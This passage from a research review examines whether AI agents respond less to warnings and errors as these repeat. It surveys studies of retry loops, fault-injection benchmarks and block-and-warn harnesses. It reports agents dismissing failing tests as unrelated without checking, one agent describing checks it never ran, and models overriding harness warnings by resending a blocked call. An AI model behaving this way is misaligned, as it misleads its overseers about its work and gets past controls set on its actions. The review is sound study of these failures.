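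Reliability labels had much less effect on agents that used tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answers in web search results with plausible false ones and told six models to take the attached reliability labels into account. The agents adopted the false answer in 71.5% of cases when the label was 0.10 and in 73.7% when it was 0.95. The labels "Low" and "High" made slightly more difference, with adoption at 70.3% and 74.9%. An agent with no other source might reasonably report a doubtful answer as its best guess, so adoption need not fall to 10%. But a difference of about two points between labels of 0.10 and 0.95 is hard to defend as good inference.

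Many of these agents had noticed the problem. When Yang and colleagues corrupted the output of a code executor, two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they went on to use the false result. A habituated agent might also notice a warning and not act on it, but these models' failure to act did not result from a long series of repeated warnings.

### Records that a model can read

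A record of a source's past reports is closer to what an agent has in its context than a stated percentage, which is a claim about the source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record of reports that later proved correct. They then swapped only the two records. In separate requests, they asked each model which source had the better record and which claim it supported.

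Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the sources' histories did not change its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and its choices reversed completely with the swap. The swap shifted choices by 88 percentage points for Kimi-K2.6, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4. The disputes had no objectively correct answer, so a small shift isn't strictly an error. But a model that recognises the better record and gives it no weight would also be unlikely to discount a warning because of the warning's record. If such a model began responding less to harmless warnings, rational discounting would be a poor explanation.

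Smaller models can ignore a peer's track record even when it is extreme. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions with the help of two peers, one of which had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other wrong in all five. At test time they reversed the roles, so that the previously reliable peer was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% for Qwen 2.5-3B and from 86.5% to 83.8% for Llama 3.2-3B. In this comparison the models could also read the peers' current reasoning, which was a better guide than the record once the roles changed.

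The form of the record also matters. A harness that compacts a long history might replace 20 logged warnings with one sentence that counts them. An ideal observer would treat the two the same way. Li and colleagues gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and used the shift in the models' estimates to measure how many observations the earlier belief was worth. Depending on the model, the 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 observations as a list and 9 to 151 as a count. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. Compaction could therefore make an agent's trust in a warning easier or harder to change, even though the evidence is the same.

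### Records that build up over time

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) provides the closest analogue to an agent that stops checking warnings. In its cooperative game, four agents try to escape from a room by assembling a four-part password, and each knows only its own part. An agent can spend a coin to verify another part. A wrong password kills the agent who offers it, but if nobody offers a password, a random agent dies. The tested model ran three of the agents, and a script controlled the fourth. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games.

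When the scripted partner was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. This decline alone could be habituation, because the models had also seen more games. But in runs with the same number of games where the partner made one mistake at the start, later checks averaged 2.1 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.1, so for these two models the decline depended partly on the partner's record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.2 checks per game in both conditions, so its total did not vary with the partner's record in this comparison. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each schedule of failures.

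The spacing of the failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after two mistakes in a row, compared with 24% after two mistakes far apart. Chen treats this as a departure from simple counting of evidence, since both schedules had the same number of failures and the spread-out one included a more recent failure. It may still be reasonable, because a reasoner who thinks partners go through bad spells should learn more from two failures together than from two isolated ones.

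Other agents settle on a source before they have learned much about it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 delegated 50 arithmetic questions to two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In many of the 30 runs, the models committed to one peer within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one. A ten-point gap is hard to detect in 50 rounds, but a standard algorithm that tries the less-tested option chose the better peer more consistently. An agent could make the same mistake with warnings if it dismissed one after two harmless occurrences and never checked it again. This would look like rapid habituation, but the cause would be a conclusion drawn from too little evidence.

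A record can also go out of date. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) silently changed which group of tools was reliable mid-session. Some models had settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Less capable models often left out the reliable group, whereas frontier models kept calling it alongside the others. *Experience Rot* (2026), which tests whether agents check a changed environment before reusing past experience, found that hand-written histories changed the measured harm from that experience. Frozen-history tests of warnings should therefore use the agent's own earlier actions where possible.

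In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) calculated the best action at every step of 324 scenarios, nine of which concern responses to alarms. They also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differ in the evidence or in the process behind it. The best action changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in both histories of all 36 pairs, and the other six models did so in 29 to 35. When the models made mistakes about checking, they more often checked too much than too little. In 32 scenarios where testing was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Habituation would push towards too few checks, but each scenario has only three decisions, so a slow decline would have had no time to develop.

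A test with security alerts produced the opposite error. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model decided which alerts a human analyst should see. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it saw included part of an attack. Of the 114 scored alerts, 65 were real, so the base rate in this test did not justify closing so many. The model may have expected most alerts to be false before it saw any, in which case repetition did not cause the error.

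## What transcripts of benchmark runs and deployed agents show

Unlike tests that use records written by researchers, transcripts of benchmark runs and everyday use show how agents respond to errors that arise in their own work. They contain many retry loops and many failures that an agent noticed and then ignored. But the studies that collected them count loops, failures or final outcomes, and none compares an agent's response to the first occurrence of an error with its responses to later ones. These studies can therefore show that agents ignore errors, but not that agents respond less as errors repeat.

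### Retry loops in bug reports and failure counts

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 well-discussed reports from the public issue trackers of four open-source projects: two command-line agents, Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of the reports, the failure depended both on a particular response from the model and on how the harness handled it. Thirty-three of these failures were retry loops.

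| Project | Type | Bugs in the sample | Retry loops | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-CLI | Command-line product | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Codex | Command-line product | 82 | 11 | 13% |
| LangChain | Framework | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| CrewAI | Framework | 36 | 1 | 3% |

The harness explains the loops in command-line products better than the idea that their models pay less attention to errors. An agent can't get into a retry loop if its harness stops at the first error. Of the 33 loops, 19 began when the model gave a tool an argument that the harness did not expect. In LangChain, 11 of the 12 bugs that began this way ended in a crash, because the framework often passes the underlying program error up without handling it. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 showed the user a raw error message. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model and lets it try again, and there 13 of 29 became loops.

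The shares are also only roughly comparable, because the researchers set different thresholds for how much discussion a report needed. Bug reports aren't a representative sample of runs either, because a user whose agent recovers at the second error has nothing to report.

In Gemini-CLI issue 5629, the agent got stuck in one of these loops while trying to replace a passage in a file. The passage it supplied did not exactly match any text in the file, so the tool returned an error saying it had found "0 occurrences". The agent reread the file, tried another edit with the same fault and got the same error, repeating this cycle until it reached the step limit or the user closed the session. Rereading the file is a sensible response to that error, and the agent kept doing it. Its response rate did not decline under either way of counting, since it stayed high throughout if rereading counts as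 a change of course and was zero from the start if only a corrected edit counts.

In some reports, the model had little or nothing to do with the repetition. In Gemini-CLI issue 13292, the session's history ended up with unequal numbers of tool calls and tool results, and the server then answered every new prompt with the same error. The model could not have prevented this. Codex issue 13491 describes a loop without error messages, in which a sub-agent inherited the conversation of the agent that had created it, took the instructions to delegate as its own, and tried to create further sub-agents.

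Failure counts from research systems have a similar limitation. Cemri and Pan (2025) sorted the failures of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents work together, into 14 types, a taxonomy called MAST. The most common type, at 15.7%, was step repetition, in which an agent redoes earlier steps without making progress. The 14 shares add up to 100%, so this is about one in six labelled failures, not one in six runs. The systems also ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MAST has a type for ignoring another agent's input but none for ignoring a tool's error message, so labellers would have had to file that behaviour under another type.

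*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents that diagnose outages in cloud software from saved logs. It gives the same 15.7% for step repetition, probably reprinted from the original. In its own measurements, about 12% of tool calls by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, duplicated an earlier call. The vast majority of these duplicates were failed calls that the agent repeated without correction. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* suggests much less exact repetition, since fewer than 2% of its trials contained a run of identical repeats, although the two studies count different things.

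Repetition was a poor guide to whether a run would fail. With Gemini-3-Flash, agents repeated steps in at least 59% of both successful and failed runs. Incorrect verification, in which an agent wrongly accepts its own work, appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Agents in these tests could repeat steps several times and still succeed, but an agent that accepted a wrong diagnosis usually had no later chance to correct it.

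### Loops that come from the program

Loops can also come from the code around the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or a tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Their scanner, which reads code without executing it, flagged 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (about 0.7% of those searched). The reviewers also found seven that the scanner had missed.

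In one confirmed case, a project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The model never receives the error message, although a log of the calls might look as if the model were ignoring errors.

A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA contains a loop that adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the conversation whenever the model returns an empty reply, then tries again. If the model kept returning nothing, the context would fill up with identical copies of that instruction. This would be close to an ideal habituation experiment, because the cue repeats and there is no failed call for the model to copy. Hou and colleagues found the loop by reading the code rather than by watching a run, so it isn't known how any model behaves inside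 it.

The scan shows what the code permits. It leaves out loops in which an agent keeps running without making progress, because nobody can recognise those from the code alone. It also doesn't fully separate the program's role from the model's. All 68 loops lacked an effective limit, but in 26 of them the model's output determined when to stop, and in 28 a tool's result could start another round (a loop could belong to both groups). In the loops that depend on the model, its output starts each new round and the missing limit lets the rounds continue.

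The harness can also cause repetition by removing context the model needs. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a change to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once after a session had been idle. Instead, a bug cleared it on every later turn, which left Claude "forgetful and repetitive" until Anthropic fixed the problem about two weeks later. Chen and colleagues describe a related case in Codex issue 5957, where compaction dropped the record of files the agent had already edited, and the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just begun. To tell lost context from indifference, a reader needs a log of exactly what the model received on each turn, which an ordinary transcript of the conversation may not include.

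### Failing tests that agents call unrelated

An agent that reads a failing test, explains it away and moves on is harder to spot than one stuck in a loop. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *FeatureArc* how often current frontier models do this. They had ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop 73 software features in stages, with each agent extending its own code from the stage before. The agents could write and run their own tests, but hidden tests, whose results the agents never learned, determined whether each stage had succeeded.

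Across all ten agents, 367 of 2,630 stages ended with the agent's own last test run failing. In 321 of those (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it started. An agent can easily check such a claim by running the same test on the code as it stood at the beginning of the stage, but the agents had done this in only 23 of the 321 cases (7%). Hunyuan 4 Preview, a model from Tencent, where most of the researchers work, dismissed the failure in 44 of 46 stages and had checked in five.

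Three language models read the transcripts and assigned these labels. The first author labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them 92% of the time on how the agent had ended the stage. The published results include the labels but not the agents' own words or the number of dismissals that were correct.

The hidden tests offer some indirect evidence on that. Stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests of the new feature 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for stages that ended with a passing one. For Claude Opus 5.5 the two figures were nearly equal, at 68.1% and 68.6%. If most of the failures that agents left behind had been real defects in the new feature, the stages that ended with them should have done much worse than this. So a good number of the dismissals were probably right, or at least did no harm to the new feature. (These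 hidden tests do not cover older parts of the program, which the agent might have broken.)

An agent can judge a failing test correctly without good reason for its judgment. An unrelated failure and a real defect can look alike in the output, and a baseline run would usually show which one it is. The agents skipped that run and relied on a general expectation that such failures are harmless. This was risky in this benchmark because later stages build on the faulty code, so a missed defect could do a lot of damage.

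The 87.5% figure covers only the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, so it doesn't measure how often agents dismiss failing tests in general. If an agent saw a failure, repaired the code and ran the test again with a pass, that stage was not counted. Nearly three quarters of all stages ended with a passing test. Testing whether agents checked less often as failures accumulated would require every failing test from the middle of a stage, in order. The final results alone are not enough, because they supply only about one failing test for every two runs.

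In the same study, agents never noticed the earlier error in 95% of the stages that followed a failed stage. This is not clear evidence of habituation, because an agent has to detect a signal before it can become habituated to it. The agents could not see the hidden tests and nobody told them the results, so in many cases there may have been no cue to respond to. In the 50 stages where an agent did notice an earlier error, it repaired the error in 34. Agents failed to notice errors more often than they failed to repair the ones they had noticed.

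Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models, describe similar lapses in ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Mythos 5 covers 886 real sessions inside the company and identifies six recurring patterns of failure. The failures include skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the card for that model lists ways it falls short of a human researcher, including skipping easy checks and ignoring corrections. Ignoring a correction is closer to ignoring a warning than skipping a check is, because someone has told the model that it is wrong. But a list of failure types doesn't show whether the model was more likely to act on early corrections than on later ones.

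Anyone who goes back to the transcripts to count responses should rely on the tool calls, not the agent's description of them. In Codex issue 6562, from Chen and colleagues' collection, the agent described starting an application, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a request, but the harness recorded no such calls. A count based on the agent's description would have included this as a careful check.

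### How selection produces a falling response rate

Even if the response rate, properly counted, falls from one occurrence to the next, that doesn't show that any agent changed. Responsive runs drop out first, as in the earlier example of 100 runs, and this selection can produce exactly the same totals as habituation.

In half of 1,000 hypothetical runs, the agent responds to any cue with probability 0.8, and in the other half with probability 0.2. These probabilities never change, and the cue goes away once the agent responds.

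| Occurrence | Runs that see the cue | Of these, with probability 0.8 | With probability 0.2 | Runs that respond | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 160 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 340 | 20 | 320 | 80 | 0.24 |

More generally, if a share $w_i$ of the runs responds with probability $p_i$, the observed rate is

$$R(k) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, p_i \, (1-p_i)^{k-1}}{\sum_i w_i \, (1-p_i)^{k-1}}.$$

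The factor $(1-p_i)^{k-1}$ is the chance that a run is still stuck when the $k$-th cue arrives. It shrinks fastest for the most responsive runs, so $R(k)$ falls towards the lowest $p_i$ among the runs.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 runs are alike, and that habituation lowers every agent's probability of responding from 0.50 to 0.32 and then to 0.24. The expected number of responses at each occurrence would be the same in both situations, so no analysis of these totals could tell them apart.

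Following individual runs does not help here either. The cue disappears once the agent responds, so any run that reaches a third cue must have failed to respond to the first two. At the third cue, the agent can only respond for the first time or fail again, whatever its underlying tendency. Comparing responses within a run is useful only if the cue can return after the agent responds, or if the run contains several separate problems.

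In a study of a related question, Wang and colleagues removed some of the selection by comparing agents that faced the same stage of the same task. Without this control, agents passed the hidden tests of the next stage's new feature 70.2% of the time after a stage they had passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one they had failed. With it, the averages were 72.6% and 29.0%, so task difficulty explains little of the gap. The agents in each comparison still differed in ability, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

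The part of the gap that selection doesn't explain need not come from a change in how the agents respond, because the faulty code stays in place after a failed stage. Wang and colleagues traced 72.9% of later failures at least partly to defects from earlier stages. The agents also made slightly more tool calls after a failed stage than after a passed one (4% to 18% more at the median, for the nine agents that used the same harness), which suggests that they had not stopped trying.

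Selection would be much less of a problem if the cue kept appearing whatever the agent did, because no run would drop out because the agent responded. A frozen-history test also avoids this problem.

### Errors that a model would make again anyway

When an agent makes the same mistake twice, whatever caused the first mistake is usually still present, since the task and the model's weights are the same. The model may have reached the same wrong answer again just as it would have without any history, so the repetition doesn't by itself show that the agent disregarded the first error message.

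*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Each model attempted every problem 24 times without seeing its other attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, two wrong attempts counted as the same error if their final answers matched. On two sets of programming tasks, LiveCodeBench (LCB) and MBPP+, wrong attempts counted as the same error if the tests returned identical feedback.

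Many of the wrong attempts repeated an earlier one. The rates for Qwen and Olmo were 45.7% and 47.4% on MATH-500, 61.8% and 40.5% on LCB, and 77.3% and 78.0% on MBPP+. The figures for code may overstate how similar the attempts were, since two different programs can fail a test with the same output.

These rates also count a match with any earlier wrong attempt, and there could be as many as 23 of those. In a retry loop, the usual question is whether the agent repeats the error it just made, so a fairer baseline is the chance that a fresh attempt fails in the same way as one particular wrong answer. The researchers also calculated that chance and compared it with what the models did when they could see their last wrong answer and the feedback on it.

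| Model | Benchmark | Fresh attempt repeats a given error | Repeats it with the answer and feedback in view | Repeats it with the answer in view but no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 16.6% | 60.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | LCB | 23.3% | 41.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | MBPP+ | 40.9% | 55.4% | 85.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 21.0% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | LCB | 9.7% | 27.4% | 47.1% |
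| Olmo-3-7B | MBPP+ | 38.2% | 36.4% | 78.9% |

(The condition without feedback came from a separate set of runs, whose own baselines were a little different, between 10.5% and 44.8%.)

Even with no earlier failure in its context, a model repeated a particular error about 10% to 41% of the time, so two identical failures in a row are weak evidence that it ignored anything.

The row for Olmo on MBPP+ shows that comparison with a baseline alone can hide the effect of feedback. The model repeated its error 36.4% of the time after seeing the failing tests, and would have made the same error 38.2% of the time from scratch. With the old answer in view and no feedback, the rate was 78.9%. Seeing the old answer apparently made the model more likely to repeat the error, while the feedback made it less likely to, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Some of the repetition without feedback was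 reasonable, because the model had no way of knowing that its answer was wrong and had less reason to change it.

The researchers also did the reverse, removing the old answer and keeping the feedback. On MATH-500, where the only feedback was that the answer was incorrect, this cut Qwen's repeat rate from 51.6% to 12.4%. (These averages weight problems equally, so they differ slightly from those in the table.) The effect was much smaller for Qwen on code, and Olmo showed no clear difference on MBPP+. Copying would explain the MATH-500 result, but the model could also be re-evaluating its old solution and again judging it correct. A more direct test of copying is to measure how the recorded text changes the model's log-probability for the failed answer.

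Re-derivation can even produce the same falling curve as selection. A hypothetical agent that can't read its history never sees an error message. On half of its tasks it makes the same failing call with probability 0.2 at each step, and on the other half with probability 0.8. It therefore "changes course" with probability 0.8 on the first half and 0.2 on the second, and its overall response rate falls from 0.50 after the first failure to 0.32 after the second and 0.24 after the third.

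There is also some evidence of re-derivation in larger systems, where the earlier steps of a run matter too. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) tried to reproduce 536 recorded failures of multi-agent systems in two ways, by restarting the whole task and by restoring the recorded steps up to the point of failure and letting the system continue. A run counted only if it failed in the same specific way. In the largest group of failures, restoring the history reproduced the failure more often than restarting did, by 9.8 percentage points on the first attempt and 6.8 points when there were three attempts. Since the restored history stopped where the failure began, it seems that the steps leading up to a mistake can make it more likely to recur even when there is no failed call to copy.

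The corresponding check for a retry loop in a transcript is to go back to the step before the first failure and sample the model's next action many times. Suppose the model chooses the failing call 70% of the time at that step, and 40% of the time after it has seen the error. The transcripts will contain many repeats, even though the error message cuts the chance of the failing call by almost half. If the model habituated, that chance would rise from 40% back towards 70% as the same error recurred.

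Chen, Xu and colleagues found the first half of that pattern: their models responded to being told they were wrong. Feedback lowered the repeat rate from 62.8% to 35.9%, averaged over both models and all three benchmarks. But the context never held more than the latest wrong answer and the feedback on it, so the results don't show whether a second or fifth failure would have had more effect, less or the same.

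## Tests that insert failures and warnings into a run

Researchers can tell whether a fifth failure affects an agent less than a first only if they control how many failures the agent has already met. In ordinary transcripts, the agent's own behaviour determines that number, which creates selection bias. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 instead control part of the run by giving models a history in which the agent is already stuck, making a tool fail on purpose, or adding warnings.

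### Histories that already contain a loop

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing accumulation. They ran agents on every task in WebArena, a set of locally hosted websites for testing web agents, using models that included GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. They used a script to find repeated actions in the records, then checked by hand that the agents' own invalid actions, not a website malfunction, had caused the repetition. They saved the histories up to the third repetition, and added some that ran to the sixth as a more extreme case. Thirteen models then received these histories as their own and chose the next action.

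In one history, the agent, looking for an order dated 19 April 2023, clicks three times on element 1492, which does not exist. Its stated reason is first to reach page 2 of the order list, then page 1, then page 2 again. In one continuation, the model writes that it needs page 1 and clicks 1492 a fourth time. In another, it writes that it has clicked the same link repeatedly with no effect, and tries element 1488.

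Another model, o4-mini, scored the answers. An answer got 2 points if it acknowledged the repetition and did something else, 1 point if it did something else without mentioning the repetition, and 0 if it repeated the action without acknowledging the repetition. Zhang and colleagues published the share of zeros and the average score. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming a score of 1 counts half as much as a 2.

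| Model | Repeats the action | Changes it without comment | Acknowledges the loop and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 5% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% | 11% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 17% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 3% | 38% |

All of these models are at least a year and a half old, so the rates are not a guide to current agents. The rates also depend on how the model picks its words. The table uses greedy decoding. With ordinary random sampling, GPT-4o's rate was 23.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, and DeepSeek-chat's rose from 41.7% to 47.1%.

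The most useful comparison for habituation would be between the third and sixth repetitions, but Zhang and colleagues report only one rate per model, which pools the two. Even separate rates could mislead, because a run that reaches a sixth repetition probably contains a harder problem than one that ends at the third. A fair comparison would use two snapshots of the same run.

Even a higher rate at the sixth repetition could have several causes. By then, the history contains more clicks for the model to copy. The benchmark also has no version of the history without the earlier clicks, so it isn't known how often a model would choose element 1492 anyway. The published example lists the agent's thoughts and clicks but no error message. If the models saw nothing more, their only sign of failure was a page that didn't change, which gave them little to get used to.

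The three scoring descriptions also omit the case that would matter most here, in which an agent writes "I have clicked this three times" and then clicks again. That agent would have noticed the signal but failed to act on it, whereas an agent that scores 0 may never have noticed it.

The benchmark's companion test, in which errors are visible, uses coding runs where GPT-4o submitted a fix even though its last check had printed an error or a warning. The test stops each run right after that output. In one example, an agent said a crash was unrelated to its change, although its own edit had caused it, much like the coding agents in *FeatureArc* that dismissed failing tests. On average across the 13 models, 30% of answers treated the bug as fixed or stopped working on it, compared with 36% that repeated the action in the web histories. The tasks differ too much for that gap to measure the effect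 of repetition.

GPT-4o made the mistake again in only 31% of these histories, although they all came from runs in which it had originally made the mistake. A single lapse in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of what a model usually does at that point.

### One fault per run

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measures how agents respond to a fault they have not met before. In its 1,920 trials, six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. The Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families each supplied a standard model and a reasoning model, which deliberates in text before it acts. In four fifths of the trials, the harness was set to insert a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value that looked normal.

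A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a silently wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. The rates for the three explicit errors were almost identical, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although the errors require different repairs.

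Each fault occurs only once, and later calls behave normally. The study therefore estimates the response to the first occurrence, $R(1)$, and can't show whether agents habituate to the inserted fault. The estimate of 91.3% is still useful because it leaves plenty of room for a decline.

Agents also called one tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. The inserted fault occurred only once, so the second and third calls either worked or failed for some other reason, and these sequences are not three responses to the same error. Some may be ordinary work, such as sending three messages, but the study doesn't show how many because it gives no figure for fault-free trials.

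The result also depends on which response a test measures. Reasoning models treated the fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard version from the same family, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Neither kind recovered more often. The two measures moved in opposite directions after one fault and could also do so over a series, so a test of habituation should record both.

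The simulated services sometimes return errors of their own, such as a failed login, so some of the released trajectories may contain a real series of errors, with a natural error before the inserted one. In the clean trials where the judged call returned a natural error, agents acknowledged 90% of them. Every trial stops after 15 tool calls, so long series are impossible.

### Warnings that come back after every violation

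In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) let warnings recur without a fixed limit. They gave seven open models, from Gemma-4-26B-A4B to Kimi-K2.6, tasks with a strict procedure. In one task, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, and passes all the results to a final tool. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from general knowledge.

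In the block-and-warn condition, the harness checks each call before running it. If the call breaks a rule that can be evaluated at that point, the harness blocks it and returns a warning. If the model's next call is byte-for-byte identical to the blocked one, the harness treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. If the next call is different but also breaks such a rule, the harness blocks it and warns again.

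| Kind of rule | Warning events | Overrides | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between branches | 1,213 | 2 | 0.16% |
| Arguments given in the task | 61,111 | 2,492 | 4.08% |
| Order of the calls | 62,811 | 680 | 1.08% |
| Number of calls | 10,088 | 50 | 0.50% |

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that models comply with warnings in the vast majority of cases. But they count a model as having "listened" if it does not send the identical call on its next turn. A model that changes one number and breaks the same rule again counts as having listened, and it gets another warning. It could do this after every warning in a run without ever following the procedure. If warnings gradually became less effective at correcting the model, this table would show more warning events but not more overrides.

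The number of events is hard to interpret as well. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the smallest model, accounts for about 47,000 of the argument events and 49,000 of the order events, or roughly 267 per run over 360 runs. Yet the budget was 20 to 60 tool calls per run depending on difficulty, which comes to

$$72 \times (20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60) = 14{,}400$$

calls at most for the whole set, with 72 runs at each of five levels. That is more than six events for every call the budget allowed. Perhaps the harness logged a separate event for each rule that a single call broke, or perhaps blocked calls did not use up the budget. Elkoussy and Perez don't say which. If one call could produce many events, the model may have read far fewer warnings than the total suggests. The same model also produced about 70% of all the events, so the pooled override rates describe it more than they describe the other six.

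These figures leave it doubtful that agents obey each warning, because "listened" is such a weak test. They also can't show whether agents learn from a series of warnings. That would require knowing how often the next call breaks the same rule after the first warning about it, after the second, and so on, and the study doesn't provide those counts.

A third condition, soft-block, gives some indirect evidence. In it, the harness ends the run once the agent has broken the same rule three times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy was 78.6% with unlimited warnings but 32.5% with this cutoff, and Gemma-4-31B's was 91.1% and 50.0%. Many of these two models' successes under unlimited warnings therefore probably came from runs in which they had already broken one rule three times. Gemma-4-26B-A4B's accuracy was about 30% with unlimited warnings and 32.5% with none, so the warnings did not improve it. Since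 its accuracy was already low without warnings, the model may have been unable to carry out the procedure.

Overrides always worked, so a model could have learned from the series that sending a blocked call twice gets it through. Some models also had reason to override the warnings. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of its answers right while often calling tools in the wrong order, and with the warnings its accuracy fell to 71.1%. An agent aiming only for the right answer might reasonably have overridden the warnings, much as the students in the app store clicked through permission screens. Overrides were rare across the seven models, but the totals aren't broken down by position in the run, so they can't show whether overrides became more common late in a run.

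### Warnings that stand in the instructions

A warning can also be part of the tool descriptions, so that the model reads it before every action. Li (2026) tested such a warning in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a study of actions that should happen only once, such as charging a customer. If such a call times out, the charge may still have gone through, so retrying without checking can charge the customer twice. The study covers 25,930 runs of nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a sandbox of simulated services.

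The six frontier models responded well to a first error when they could check what had happened. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, they created a duplicate 0.5% of the time, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models created a duplicate 18% of the time.

A count of repeated calls in these runs does not distinguish an agent that checked before retrying from one that did not. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post and got a timeout. It looked at the list of posts, did not find the new one, and published it again. The first request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, so the post appeared twice. In another run, GPT-5.4-mini got a server error after sending an email and immediately sent the same email again, although the first had gone out.

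Li then added a sentence to the description of every tool that changes something, warning that the action is not idempotent (repeating it has a further effect). The share of runs with a duplicate went from 22% to 24% over 216 matched runs, a difference of about four runs, so the warning had no visible benefit.

This result is not evidence of habituation, because Li did not test whether the warning worked better when it appeared on one tool only. The warning may also have added little information, since the original descriptions already mentioned, for example, that sent emails can't be recalled. Such a warning also could not have prevented many of the duplicates. When a request was still in flight, frontier models duplicated it in 56% of runs, often after checking. When the network delivered a request twice, they got a duplicate in 74% of runs without seeing an error.

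Each task also ended with a request that every action happen exactly once. Removing that sentence raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve. Most of the rise came from weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while frontier models went from 4% to 7%. An instruction given once, at the start of a run, can therefore still affect what a model does when a call fails later. The request may have changed the models' behaviour when the warning did not because it states a goal, whereas the warning states a fact about a tool. However, the two experiments don't show that one sentence is stronger than many warnings, because the warning experiment included faults that no check can resolve and this one left them out.

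Wording can also make a model less careful without any repetition. In another condition, Li had the harness check for an earlier success before passing on an identical retry, and send the model a message describing this check. In runs with a request still in flight, which the check could not detect either, GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help 3% of the time, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The message caused this change, but an observer unaware of it might conclude that the model had stopped taking timeouts seriously.

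*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* includes a similar null result. Its author added a line to the prompts of two Claude models asking them to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. One model's detection rate rose by 0.6 points and the other's by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

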